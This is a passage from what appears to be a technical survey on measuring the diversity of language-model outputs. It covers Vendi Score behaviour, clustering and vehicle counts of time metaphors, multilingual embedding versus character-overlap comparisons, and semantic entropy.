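| 300 | 0.80 | 5.13 | 1.56 |

Each new answer differs a little from all the earlier ones, and the Vendi Score counts each small difference as a new direction. But adding copies to both groups equally in the two-group set leaves its score at 1.60, because copies add no new direction.

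Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026), in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models*, proved that the expected logarithm of the Vendi Score never falls as the number of independent samples grows. This logarithm is an entropy, and the entropy of an average is at least as high as the average of the entropies. Leaving out each of n answers in turn gives n smaller sets, and the full set's matrix of coordinates is the average of theirs. The full set's entropy is therefore at least as high as the average entropy of the smaller sets.

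Statisticians have known since the 1950s that ordinary counts show the same effect. If r kinds of answer are equally common, the entropy of n samples is below the true value by about (r − 1)/(2n), once n is large compared with r. With 20 kinds and 100 answers, the shortfall is 0.095, and the effective number is about 18.2 instead of 20.

The similarity function determines whether the score eventually levels off. Ospanov and Farnia (2024), in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, show that with cosine similarity the score levels off once the number of samples is large relative to the number of coordinates in the embeddings. Vectors of 384 coordinates can vary in at most 384 independent directions, which would stop the score at about 5.4 in the example above.

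The *Gaussian kernel*, another common choice, converts the straight-line distance between two vectors into a similarity, exp(−distance²/(2σ²)), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. It allows infinitely many independent directions, so the score may keep rising for a very long time as texts are added. Ospanov and Farnia tested both functions on paragraphs that GPT-4 wrote about 100 countries, embedded in 3,072 coordinates. The Vendi Score soon levelled off with cosine similarity, but with the Gaussian kernel it was still rising at 20,000 paragraphs, about the largest sample for which the exact calculation is practical.

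Their remedy is to truncate the list of eigenvalues. Keep the t largest, add up the rest, and share that remainder equally among the ones kept:

λᵢ(truncated) = λᵢ + (1 − Sₜ)/t, where Sₜ is the sum of the t largest eigenvalues

The score is still the exponential of the entropy of these t numbers, and can't exceed t. Ospanov and Farnia prove that the number of samples needed for a stable value grows in proportion to t, whatever the similarity function. With t = 10,000, the score for the GPT-4 paragraphs settled soon after 10,000 samples. Two popular shortcuts for computing the Vendi Score on large datasets approximate this truncated score, so a paper that uses them may report the truncated score without labelling it as such.

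Truncation discards small differences, and a small t can reverse a comparison. With t = 2, truncation keeps the spread set's eigenvalues of 0.82 and 0.02 and adds 0.08 to each. The resulting 0.90 and 0.10 give a score of 1.38. The two-group set has only two nonzero eigenvalues, so its score stays at 1.60, which is now higher than the score of the spread set, even though the spread set has ten different answers.

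The RKE (Rényi Kernel Entropy) score, in the last column of the table, needs no truncation. It is one divided by the average squared similarity over all cells of the similarity table. Ospanov and Farnia prove that, for any similarity function, its error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples. Small eigenvalues have little effect on the score, which makes it stable but less sensitive to minor variation. The two-group set scores 1.42 and the spread set 1.48.

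Answer sets rarely contain more than a few hundred texts, too few for the Vendi Score to stabilise, so researchers usually compare samples of equal size. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) compares early and late text from simulations in which several language models interact. It draws ten blocks of 16 tokens from each phase, computes their Vendi Score, divides it by ten and averages over 200 draws. The average fell from 0.716 for early text to 0.696 for late text, with a 95% confidence interval for the change of −0.038 to −0.003. Ten early blocks were therefore about as varied as 7.2 unrelated blocks, and ten late blocks about as varied as 7.0.

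A comparison of two sources at equal sample sizes is fair only at that size, because their order can change as the samples grow. Suppose a source gives three completely unrelated answers equally often. Its Vendi Score is about 2.7 for ten answers and 3.0 for a hundred. The source behind the growing spread set scores 2.38 for ten and 4.09 for a hundred, so it scores lower than the first source in the small sample and higher in the large one. Ibrahim and colleagues plot scores for subsets of every size from 1 to 150, which would show such a change in order.

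## How many ideas are in a set of metaphors about time

The earlier examples used four metaphors about time, but there is also a real set large enough to try several kinds of measure on. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 language models the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time" 50 times each and plotted the 1,250 answers as points in two dimensions. They described two clusters, one comparing time to a river and a secondary one comparing it to a weaver. The plot is their main illustration of a broader claim that each model repeats itself and different models repeat one another.

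Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined the example in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They collected 750 new answers to "Write a metaphor about time" from 15 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models, and did the same for eleven other topics, such as love, food and the Internet. Jiang and colleagues gave them 2,150 answers from the original study, written by 43 models whose weights anyone can download. The plot also included closed models, so the re-analysis could not cover all the plotted answers.

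### What a two-dimensional plot leaves out

*Principal component analysis* is the usual way to reduce the embeddings, which have more than a thousand coordinates, to the two needed for a plot. It centres the vectors, finds the direction along which they vary most, and then finds the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first. Each answer is plotted by its position along these two directions, called components. The plot doesn't show differences at right angles to both components.

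Suppose 100 answers contain fourteen ideas. Eighty answers are about a river, five about a thief, four about a weaver, and the other eleven each have an idea of their own. Every other idea lies at distance 1 from the river, each in its own direction. The first two principal components then line up almost exactly with the thief and the weaver, because those are the largest groups away from the river. In a plot of these two components, the eleven single ideas land within about 0.02 of the river answers, so the plot shows three clumps instead of fourteen ideas. It captures only about 44% of the total variance.

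Jiang and colleagues did not report what percentage of the variance the two components in their plot accounted for. In the new answers, two components accounted for 25% to 41% of the variance, depending on the topic and the embedding model. The figure was about 35% for the new answers about time and 18% for the 2,150 original answers. Reaching 90% of the variance took 60 to 110 components in the new answers and 186 in the original ones.

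These figures rule out two tight clusters, because those would lie along a single line and one component would hold nearly all the variance. The figures could still fit two loose clusters with a lot of variation inside each, and Schaeffer and colleagues note that variance spread smoothly over many directions is normal for sentence embeddings. When they redrew the two-dimensional plot with their own time answers, it had about six visible groups.

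### Three ways to count clusters

To avoid relying on the plot, Schaeffer and colleagues ran three clustering methods on the first 128 coordinates of embeddings from Google's EmbeddingGemma, which is trained so that the first coordinates carry most of the information. None of the methods requires choosing the number of clusters in advance.

A *mixture model* treats each cluster as a round patch on the sphere of length-1 vectors, with a centre and a width. More patches always fit the data better, so the method penalises them. It picks the number of patches with the lowest *Bayesian information criterion*:

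BIC = q ln n − 2 ln L

where q is the number of quantities fitted, n is the number of answers and L is how probable the fitted patches make the data.

HDBSCAN finds dense regions separated by sparse ones and labels answers in the sparse regions as noise. Schaeffer and colleagues set the minimum cluster size to 15 answers.

The *spectral eigengap* method links each answer to its 20 nearest neighbours. If the links formed k separate networks, a matrix built from them would have exactly k eigenvalues equal to 0. With a few links between the networks, those eigenvalues are slightly above 0, and the method counts how many eigenvalues come before the first big jump.

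| Method | Range over twelve topics | Time, 750 new answers | Time, 750 of the original answers | Time, all 2,150 original answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture model | 22–41 | 31 | 16–18 | 42 |
| HDBSCAN | 6–17 | 11 | 2–3 | 5 |
| Spectral eigengap | 4–23 | 14 | 1–3 | 4 |

All three methods find many more than two clusters in the new answers, but their counts differ widely because each has its own rule for when two nearby groups count as separate. HDBSCAN's count depends mostly on the minimum cluster size. Across the twelve topics, the median count is 32.5 with a minimum of 5 answers, 11.5 with a minimum of 15 and 4 with a minimum of 50. With a minimum of 15, an idea that appears in 14 of the 750 answers can't form its own cluster. Schaeffer and colleagues tried 11,760 combinations of topic and settings, and 11% gave two clusters or fewer, mostly when the minimum size was above 5% of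 the answers.

The mixture model tends to find more clusters when it has more data. The penalty for adding a cluster grows with the logarithm of the number of answers, while the improvement in fit grows roughly in proportion to that number. This probably explains part of the rise from about 17 clusters in 750 original answers to 42 in all 2,150, although the larger set also came from more models. The best number of clusters can also be unclear, as in one subset of the time answers where 32, 66 and 67 clusters had nearly equal scores.

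The column for 750 original answers is the best evidence for the two-cluster description. Schaeffer and colleagues drew these samples to match the size of their own set, and two of the three methods found at most three clusters. They say this doesn't mean the answers contain only two ideas, and attribute the low counts to embeddings that lie closer together, which makes the methods merge neighbouring groups. The number of ideas can't be determined from cluster counts alone, because an embedding cluster may correspond to an idea, a style, a length or a model's habits.

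### Reading the metaphors

A more direct approach is to read each answer and write down what it compares time to, which literary critics call the metaphor's *vehicle*. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5, a language model from Anthropic, do this without embeddings. It read the answers in batches and added each new vehicle to a list. It was not allowed to merge vehicles while reading, so that the categories stayed stable. An audited merging step then combined names for the same thing, such as "conveyor belt" and "train", which reduced the list from 42 vehicles to 37.

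An answer can have several vehicles, so the percentages in the table don't add up to 100.

| Vehicle | All 750 new answers | 617 new answers with one metaphor | 2,150 original answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 85.1% | 90.2% |
| Sculptor | 18.4% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Thief | 16.4% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Weaver | 13.6% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Effective number of vehicles | 6.23 | 1.86 | 7.11 |

The river is by far the most common metaphor in every column, and the weaver never comes second. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the pattern as one dominant vehicle and a long tail of rare ones. The comparison with the plot is imperfect because the original answers don't include the closed models, which may have written more weaver metaphors.

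The effective number varies much more than the pattern does. It is 6.23 for all the new answers because 132 of them list several metaphors, often with a phrase such as "here are a few metaphors, depending on the mood". Each vehicle in a list counts separately, so a few answers can add a lot of variety. The lists come from 5 of the 15 models, and one model wrote them 86% of the time. Of the 37 vehicles, 26 appear only in lists.

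Leaving out the menus lowers the effective number to 1.86. Counting only the first metaphor in each menu gives about 2.6, with the river accounting for 76% of the answers by the published counts. All three figures come from the same labels. The choice among them depends on whether a menu of five metaphors should count as five ideas, which is reasonable if the user will read all five, or as one answer that doesn't settle on a metaphor.

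One vehicle has 85% of the answers and ten others share the rest. The effective number is 1.86, close to the 2 that two equally common vehicles would give, because the two distributions have similar entropy. A value near 2 therefore doesn't mean that there are two main ideas, and an effective number should come with the share of the most common kind.

In the original answers, one model, QwQ-32B-Preview, replied with long brainstorming lists, and its 50 answers supplied 36.8% of all the vehicles recorded. Without that model, the effective number falls from 7.11 to 2.05.

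Two checks suggest that the labels are consistent. When identical answers appeared in different batches, 98.3% of the pairs received the same labels. A separate copy of the model also relabelled 100 random answers from each collection without seeing the list, and the main vehicle it chose was among the original labels for all 100 new answers and 96 of the 100 original ones. Both checks compare the model with itself, and language models can be biased judges, but readers can check the labels themselves because a vehicle is usually a word in the answer.

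Even so, the labels don't determine how fine the categories should be. Merging "ocean" and "tide" into "river" would lower the count. Defining an idea as the vehicle plus the claim made about it, such as that no moment can be kept, would raise it. The river answers in the new set make 49 different claims, with an effective number of about 15. As Stirling points out, someone first has to decide how different two things must be to count as separate kinds.

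### Why answers about a river need not cluster together

Clustering works best if answers with the same vehicle are close together and answers with different vehicles are far apart. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested base models, which have had no training as assistants. They started the text with "Sure! Happy to help." to make the models behave like assistants, then asked each for 100 metaphors about time. The mean cosine similarity among Llama 3.1's river metaphors was only 0.69. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median of about 0.70 between answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. The two figures come from different models and prompts, but both use OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. With that embedding model, two river metaphors may be no closer than a river metaphor and a thief metaphor.

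A clustering program can then split the answers that compare time to a river into several groups by length or phrasing, and put some of them with answers about other things. An answer that lists several metaphors, such as a river, a sculptor and a thief, is also difficult to group because it gets only one vector. Such answers may well end up near one another because they share a list format.

Fortier and colleagues also show that the number of ideas depends on which models are in the set. Each model used one metaphor in most of its answers. The river made up 87% of Llama 3.1's answers, while the thief made up 85% of OLMo 3's and 76% of Qwen3's. If the three sets were combined, the river and the thief would account for at least 248 of the 300 answers, and the combined set could accurately be described as having two main clusters. With a plain prompt that didn't imitate an assistant, Llama's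 answers were more varied and included a rubber band and a worm.

### Twelve topics ranked in opposite orders

Time is an unusually good example of models repeating themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues chose their twelve topics before collecting any data, and the mean cosine between answers from the same model was highest for time, at 0.854, and lowest for food, at 0.741. In a separate test, Claude Fable 5 labeled each of 100 answers per topic with one core idea. On average, 68% of the answers about time had the same idea, a share second only to that for the topic of change. The effective number of ideas was 1.63 for time and 4.90 for nature.

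By contrast, time is the second most diverse of the twelve topics by *effective rank*, another common measure. Effective rank uses the Vendi Score's formula, but first subtracts the average embedding from each embedding and works with each component's share of the total variance. Time is the most diverse topic by the *participation ratio*, a related measure that squares the shares instead of taking their entropy.

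This happens because dividing by the total variance cancels the size of the differences, as in Graph Entropy, and leaves only the number of directions they take. Most of the metaphors about time involve a river and differ only slightly, but in many directions. Food metaphors differ much more, but in fewer directions.

Mean cosine and the idea labels closely match what a reader would probably say about the time metaphors. Effective rank measures something real, but a researcher who reported only that measure would conclude that time is one of the topics on which models are most original.

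### What both sides accept

Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the models' answers concentrate on the river, and they do not claim that the answers are diverse. Their data also reproduce Jiang and colleagues' finding that the mean cosine similarity between one model's answers to the same prompt is typically above 0.8. The average over the 15 newer models and 12 topics was 0.805. The two studies used different prompts and models, so the comparison isn't exact, but the problem appears to persist in newer models.

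Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast between river and weaver may oversimplify creative expression, and that embeddings may not capture all of its variation.

The two groups disagree about the second cluster and its implications. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, a method of choosing words that its inventors had presented as a way to increase diversity. The answers stayed very similar, and the study concluded that a general solution would have to come from training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that rare metaphors already appear under the ordinary prompt, so a different prompt might bring out more of them without new training. They also argue that a high cosine similarity such as 0.8 means little without a suitable baseline.

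Neither group knows how often people would compare time to a river. The comparison is at least as old as the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, so we could expect a model trained on human writing to use it often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers through crowdsourcing, but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

### Asking for a less obvious metaphor

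To find out how much a prompt can change, Schaeffer and colleagues tested five alternatives to "Write a metaphor about" each topic:

- asking for a "creative" metaphor
- asking for an original, memorable metaphor that avoids clichés
- suggesting inspiration from an unexpected domain, with bonus points for originality
- telling the model that it is a poet known for startling imagery
- telling the model to consider what most language models would write and then to do something different

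Each of the 15 models answered each prompt 50 times for each of the 12 topics. The poet prompt had the largest effect on the embeddings:

| Measure, averaged over topics | Plain prompt | Poet prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank within one model | 17.4 | 28.9 |
| Effective rank of all 15 models together | 43.7 | 120.2 |
| Average distance between all answers (Rao's quadratic entropy) | 0.341 | 0.443 |
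| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.99 |

All five prompts raised effective rank, both within models and for all models together. The average distance also rose, which matters because effective rank alone can rise when answers differ only slightly. The results were similar with EmbeddingGemma. However, the models generally did not become less alike, as measured by the distance between their average embeddings. That distance rose by 4% for the prompt about an unexpected domain and fell by 3% to 12% for the other four.

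The prompts also changed the length of the answers, which can affect diversity scores. The median length ranged from 0.74 times the original under the poet prompt to 3.01 times under the prompt about an unexpected domain. The poet prompt produced the largest gain in diversity and the shortest answers, so longer answers can't explain the result. Across the 60 combinations of topic and new prompt, longer answers went with smaller gains in average distance (rank correlation −0.43 within models). Shorter answers might spread out more for reasons unrelated to their content, but that can't be the whole explanation, because diversity also rose under the prompt that tripled the length.

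It is much less clear that the answers contained more ideas. Claude Fable 5 labelled the core ideas of 100 answers per topic under the plain prompt, the poet prompt and the prompt to avoid what other models would write (the avoidance prompt), and repeated the test on a second sample. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.34 under the plain prompt to 3.99 under the poet prompt and 3.97 under the avoidance prompt. Neither increase was statistically significant, and the smallest p-value in any test on the number of ideas was 0.39. The most common idea's share of the answers with a recognised idea did fall, from 48% under the plain prompt to 34% under the poet prompt and 35% under the avoidance prompt.

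The count included only ideas that appeared in at least 10 of the 100 answers. The other answers were left unclassified, and their share rose from 20% under the plain prompt to between 39% and 45% under the two new ones. Ten new ideas with four answers each would therefore add nothing to the effective number, even though a prompt for originality should produce such ideas.

If every unclassified answer had its own idea, the effective number of ideas would be roughly 8 instead of 3.34 for the plain prompt, which had 20 such answers in a hundred, and roughly 24 instead of 3.99 for the poet prompt, which had 45. The number of ideas could therefore have tripled from the plain prompt to the poet prompt or hardly changed, depending on what is in the unclassified answers. Schaeffer and colleagues did not assess the quality of the answers, so some of the unclassified ones may be strange sentences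 with no clear idea.

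## Embedding similarity and word overlap on the same text

The metaphors in the previous tests were all in English. In the October 2026 workshop paper *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues tested whether the repetition that Jiang and colleagues described also occurs in other languages. They checked their embedding results with a measure that needs no embedding model.

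Davey and colleagues took 30 prompts in each of 13 languages from OpenAssistant2, a collection of chat messages written by volunteers. Each prompt had about three answers written by different people. They also had 23 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) each answer every prompt 50 times, which gave 448,500 model answers in total.

With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the mean cosine similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model and 0.657 between people's answers. Below, *gap* refers to this difference of 0.200. The human figure compares answers from three different people, because one person can't answer the same question 50 times independently. Davey and colleagues defend comparing one model with several people by arguing that most people hear from many other people but consult the same model.

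Answers from different models had a mean similarity of 0.750. About half of the gap (0.107) therefore comes from answers from the same model being more similar to each other than to other models' answers, and the other half (0.093) from answers from different models being more similar than answers from different people.

### Overlap of four-character sequences

The measure without embeddings is the Jaccard overlap of *character 4-grams*, which are runs of four consecutive characters, including spaces. "Time is a river" contains twelve of them, starting with "Time", "ime " and "me i". It shares seven with "Time is a thief", out of 17 distinct 4-grams across the two answers, so their overlap is 7/17, or 0.41. Its overlap with "Time is a flowing stream" is 7/26, or 0.27. As with whole words, "Time is a river" overlaps more with the answer about a thief than with the one about a stream.

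Davey and colleagues measured overlap in characters because written Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words. They averaged the overlap over pairs of answers because they had 50 answers from each model but only about three from people, and a pooled count such as Distinct-n falls as the pool grows.

Suppose every answer contains 100 different 4-grams, 50 that occur in all answers and 50 that occur in no other answer. Three answers then contain 200 different 4-grams out of 300, a ratio of 0.67, while fifty answers contain 2,550 out of 5,000, a ratio of 0.51. But the overlap of any two answers is 50/150, or 0.33, in both sets. Having only three human answers makes their average overlap noisier but doesn't bias it.

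The last column of the table is the rank correlation between each measure's gaps and those from OpenAI's embeddings, across the 299 combinations of model and language.

| Measure | Same model | Different people | Gap | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.857 | 0.657 | 0.200 | – |
| BGE-M3 embeddings | 0.870 | 0.727 | 0.143 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.866 | 0.666 | 0.200 | 0.93 |
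| Character overlap | 0.275 | 0.133 | 0.141 | 0.71 |

The average gap was positive in all 13 languages under every measure. Gap sizes can't be compared between cosine and overlap because the two have different scales. An overlap of 0.275 is about twice the human figure, and a cosine of 0.857 is about 1.3 times the human figure.

Character overlap gave the gap the same sign as OpenAI's embeddings in 97.7% of the 299 combinations. But nearly all the gaps were positive (290 with embeddings and 283 with character overlap), so two unrelated measures with these totals would match about 92% of the time. The negative gaps, where the model's answers were more varied than people's, are better evidence that the two measures agree. Embeddings gave a negative gap in nine combinations, and the totals imply that character overlap did too in all nine, as well as in seven others.

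### The ranking of languages

Embeddings and character overlap agree on the sign of the gap but much less on which languages have larger gaps. The rank correlation of gaps across languages was 0.76 to 0.85 for any two embedding models, but 0.38 between embeddings and character overlap. The 0.38 depends on Basque, which had the smallest gap on every measure. Without Basque, the published gaps for OpenAI's embeddings and character overlap have a rank correlation of about 0.2.

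| Language | Gap with OpenAI's embeddings | Gap with character overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.270 (largest) | 0.142 (8th) |
| Spanish | 0.225 (4th) | 0.182 (largest) |
| German | 0.180 (10th) | 0.177 (2nd) |
| Basque | 0.076 (smallest) | 0.001 (smallest) |

Whether models are more repetitive in Russian than in German therefore depends on the measure. For Basque, even whether there is a gap depends on the measure, since the gap in word overlap is 0.001, which is practically zero. The prompts also differed between languages, so some of the variation may come from the topics.

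This matters for the paper's conclusion that a model's answers are less diverse in languages it handles well. Davey and colleagues measured how well each model translated from English into each language and found that better translation went with a larger gap. They found this association with all three embedding models but didn't test it with character overlap. It may well hold there too, but agreement among three embedding models is weaker evidence when character overlap is known to rank the languages differently.

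### Checking for length

The models' answers averaged 2,337 characters and people's averaged 585. Length alone can raise cosine similarity. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) tested this by cutting the same 20,000 comments to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. Between 10 and 150 words, a score that is essentially the average cosine between comments rose from 0.904 to 0.968 with one embedding model and from 0.452 to 0.612 with another. The comments' authors and topics were the same at every length.

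Davey and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only the first 500 characters of each answer. The gap in character overlap fell from 0.141 to 0.138, and the gap with BGE-M3, tested on 10 of the 50 answers, fell from 0.143 to 0.134. Length doesn't seem to explain much of either gap. They didn't shorten the answers for OpenAI's embeddings, so it is unclear how much of the 0.200 gap comes from length.

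The 500-character cap corrects only crudely for length. It shortened 80% of the models' answers but only 38% of people's, so it mostly compares the opening of a model's answer with a complete human one. Models often start their replies in similar ways, so the cap may have made them look more alike than complete answers of that length would. Five of the Qwen3 models also write out their reasoning before answering, and Davey and colleagues kept that reasoning in the text, so the first 500 characters from those models probably contain no answer. A better test would ask the models for shorter answers, because in 63% of the combinations of model and prompt, none of the 50 answers was as short as people's.

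### What the two kinds of measure have in common

If the three embedding models had learned mostly from English, they might place all texts in other languages close together, and so agree with one another and all be wrong. Character overlap involves no training, so it can't have this bias. Its agreement with the embeddings is good evidence that the language models' answers are more alike than people's, and that the result doesn't come from a single method of measurement.

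Answers can score as similar on both measures and still contain different ideas. For example, a model could answer "Should I rent or buy a home?" 50 times with the same headings, list of costs and closing sentence, but recommend renting in half of the answers and buying in the other half. Character overlap would be high because the wording is nearly the same, and the cosine would probably be high because the topic and structure are the same. Both measures would miss the difference in the recommendation, which matters most to the person asking.

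The two measures also aren't fully independent, because embeddings respond to shared words. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) tests this with sets of three texts: an original, a paraphrase, and a third text that shares many words with the original but means something else. Models should place the paraphrase closer to the original, but errors caused by shared words persisted from the early layers to the late ones. Some of the agreement between cosine similarity and character overlap may therefore come from wording, which affects both.

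Embedding similarity and word overlap are most likely to disagree when answers repeat an idea in new words. Zhang and colleagues compare two sets of four sentences about a couple walking their dog in a park. One set contains mostly rewordings of one sentence, such as "Every morning, the couple and their dog take a walk in the park". The other includes a walk without the dog. The set of rewordings is more diverse by the score based on Self-BLEU, at 0.593 against 0.486, but less diverse by a version of the Vendi Score computed from embeddings, at 1.92 against 2.69. Most readers would also call it less diverse.

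Measures that use no embeddings can also disagree with one another. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) reports the Shannon entropy of two grammatical features in news text by people and by language models. Higher entropy means more variety. For sentence constructions, people's text had the highest entropy, 3.342, and the models' ranged from 3.221 to 3.284. For lexical types, which are fine-grained grammatical classes of words, people's text had an entropy of 4.727, and all but one of the models had higher entropy, up to 4.877.

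### Long conversations among models

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, word counts and embeddings appear to move in opposite directions on the same text. Weiyi Kong and colleagues had three copies of a language model talk to one another with no task, and their prompt said only that the models were in an infinite space without rules. The main experiment had 15 conversations of 1,000 rounds, three for each of five models. The measures changed as follows:

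| Measure | Based on | Change during the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Running count of different words | words | rises throughout |
| New words per 100 words | words | 4.74 in rounds 1–200, 0.70 in rounds 801–1,000 |
| Effective number of topics | words | 2.38 in the first 100 rounds, 1.65 in the last 100 |
| Cosine distance from the first ten rounds | embeddings | rises early, then levels off at about 0.19 |
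| Vendi Score of ten short blocks, divided by ten | embeddings | 0.716 in the first third, 0.696 in the last third |

Kong and colleagues also found that the distance between separate conversations by the same model stayed low. They conclude that the models' vocabulary keeps growing while the range of meanings narrows.

However, the running count can't fall, and it would rise even in a very repetitive conversation if someone occasionally used a new word. The rate of new words fell by 85%, which fits the embedding results much better than the running count.

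Kong and colleagues compared the count of distinct words with the count expected if the same total number of words were drawn at random, using the word frequencies of the whole conversation. After 500 rounds the real count was 3,572, against 3,382 expected, and late in the conversations new words appeared about twice as often as expected. Part of this difference comes from the method. A word that occurs once in the whole conversation has only about a 63% chance of being drawn, so the random count must end below the real one, whatever order the words came in.

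The distance from the first ten rounds can level off even if the conversation isn't narrowing, because it can keep moving to new subjects that are all about equally far from its starting point. The Vendi Score doesn't depend on the starting point, but it fell by only 3%.

The strongest sign of narrowing comes from a word-based measure. Kong and colleagues used *latent Dirichlet allocation*, a method that treats groups of words that tend to occur together as topics, to estimate the mix of topics in each ten-round block. The effective number of topics fell by 31%, and topics narrowed in all 60 combinations of settings and random starting points that they tried. Word-based and embedding-based measures both indicate that the conversations narrowed, except for the running total, which indicates the opposite.

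The two kinds of measure also agreed when Kong and colleagues compared the models with people. They gave groups of models the opening questions from six Reddit discussions and compared 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from each source. People used more different words and had a higher normalised Vendi Score (0.562, compared with 0.249 for the models). The Reddit threads had many more participants than the three-model conversations, but adjusting for this reduced the difference in Vendi Score only from 0.313 to 0.225.

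### A blinded check of cosine distance

Kong and colleagues also tested whether cosine distance follows differences in meaning. They drew 200 pairs of ten-round blocks, 40 from each fifth of the range of distances. Two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, rated how similar each pair was in meaning from 1 to 5. The raters saw only the text, not the distances or the names of the models that wrote it.

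Pairs with greater cosine distance tended to get lower ratings, with a rank correlation of −0.861 for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.717 for Claude Opus 5. The two models gave the same rating to 68% of the pairs, and their ratings barely changed when they saw 20 of the pairs again in reverse order. No people rated the pairs, so the check shows only that cosine distance matches the judgment of other language models.

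The check also provides little evidence about changes within one conversation. The 1,500 blocks form 1,124,250 pairs, but only 74,250 of these (6.6%) come from the same conversation, so a random sample of 200 pairs should include about 13 of them. Around 80% of all pairs come from two different models, which often settle on different subjects, so the two blocks are easier to tell apart. Cosine distance could work well on such pairs and still be unreliable for the small shifts within one conversation, which the claim about narrowing depends on.

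### When the text makes no sense

Some of the highest diversity scores in Davey and colleagues' data came from broken output. Gemma-3 270M and Gemma-3 1B, two of the smallest models, scored as very diverse in languages such as Japanese and Basque. Davey and colleagues read the answers and found incoherent strings of characters, which lowered the average cosine. Of the 253 pairs of different models, 245 gave answers that were more alike than two people's. All eight exceptions involved Gemma-3 270M or Qwen3 0.6B, another very small model that often produced broken output outside English.

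Character overlap has the same problem, because random strings share few 4-grams. On garbled text, both kinds of measure can be misleading even when they agree.

In the long conversations, garbled text raised the count of different words but lowered the distances between embeddings. When Kong and colleagues raised the temperature for word choice from 0 to 2, much of the text turned into fragments of several languages and computer code. The average running count of different words grew about 36-fold for Phi-4 and 21-fold for GPT-4-mini, but the cosine distance from the start of the conversation fell from 0.15 to 0.02 for Phi-4 and from 0.11 to 0.03 for GPT-4-mini. The distance between separate conversations also fell, from 0.45 to 0.02 for Phi-4.

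The likely reason is that the two studies embedded different amounts of text per vector. Kong and colleagues embedded ten rounds at a time, and one long stretch of jumbled fragments probably gets nearly the same vector as another. Davey and colleagues embedded each answer separately, and the vector for a short broken answer can be far from those of both the coherent answers and the other broken ones.

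A third pattern appeared when Kong and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-7B, with rewards for moving away from its earlier output. The distance between separate conversations rose by 0.26, the only significant gain in that measure among their 13 kinds of intervention. The transcripts showed that each conversation had got stuck repeating its own nonsense, such as endless variations on "next step" in English and Chinese. The running count of distinct words gave a better warning of this because it stopped growing early.

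Incoherent text can therefore raise or lower either an embedding score or a word count. Davey and colleagues used a language-identification program to find 22 combinations of model and language in which fewer than 80% of the answers were in the right language. Leaving these out didn't weaken the link between translation skill and the gap. Such a filter catches answers in the wrong language and probably many garbled ones, but it would miss fluent nonsense in the right language.

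## Counting distinct answers by meaning

Grouping answers by meaning would separate advice to rent a home from advice to buy one, even when the wording is similar. It is difficult for a program to decide when two answers mean the same thing. One test is whether each answer follows from the other. Another is whether a reader who has seen one answer would gain anything from the second.

### Semantic entropy

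Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, wanted to catch facts that a language model makes up. When they asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. If a model's repeated answers to one question scatter over several meanings, the model probably doesn't know the answer. The method has three steps:

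1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other.
3. Compute the Shannon entropy of the groups' shares.

Entailment has to hold in both directions because a specific answer often entails a vaguer one. "Visit Rome" entails "Visit Italy", but not the reverse. An answer's meaning also depends on the question. As an answer to "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" means the same as "The capital of France is Paris." Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment in most of their experiments.

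Suppose ten people ask a model which Italian city to visit, and it words every reply differently. Six replies recommend Rome, three Florence and one Naples. The entropy is

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90

and the effective number of answers is exp(0.90) ≈ 2.45. An entropy over exact strings would be ln 10 ≈ 2.30, for an effective number of 10, because no two replies match word for word.

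This is the *discrete* version, which needs only the text, so it works equally well on people's answers. The main version weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to its words. If that weight were 0.8 for each Rome reply, 0.6 for Florence and 0.4 for Naples, the shares would become 0.69, 0.26 and 0.06, and the entropy would fall to 0.77. The two versions performed about equally well in the tests on factual questions.

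Those tests covered 30 combinations of models and question sets. For a randomly chosen pair of one wrong and one right answer, semantic entropy was higher for the wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for an entropy that ignores meaning. Grouping answers by meaning therefore adds information, although the tests were about detecting errors, not measuring variety.

The strict rule can also separate answers that most readers would put together. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. Because "1998" doesn't entail "1 October 1998", the method put them in separate groups and flagged the model as uncertain. For claims taken from biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule, which matches two answers if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other.

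### Functional equivalence

Entailment suits statements of fact but not answers such as riddles, because one riddle doesn't follow from another. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) built *NoveltyBench*, a benchmark of 1,100 prompts that have many good answers, and they needed a test that would work on all of them. They wrote 100 of the prompts, such as "Tell me a riddle" and "List a capital city in Africa", and took the other 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. They call two answers *functionally equivalent* if a user who has seen one would be unlikely to benefit from seeing the other. For example, two stories with the same plot and different character names are equivalent.

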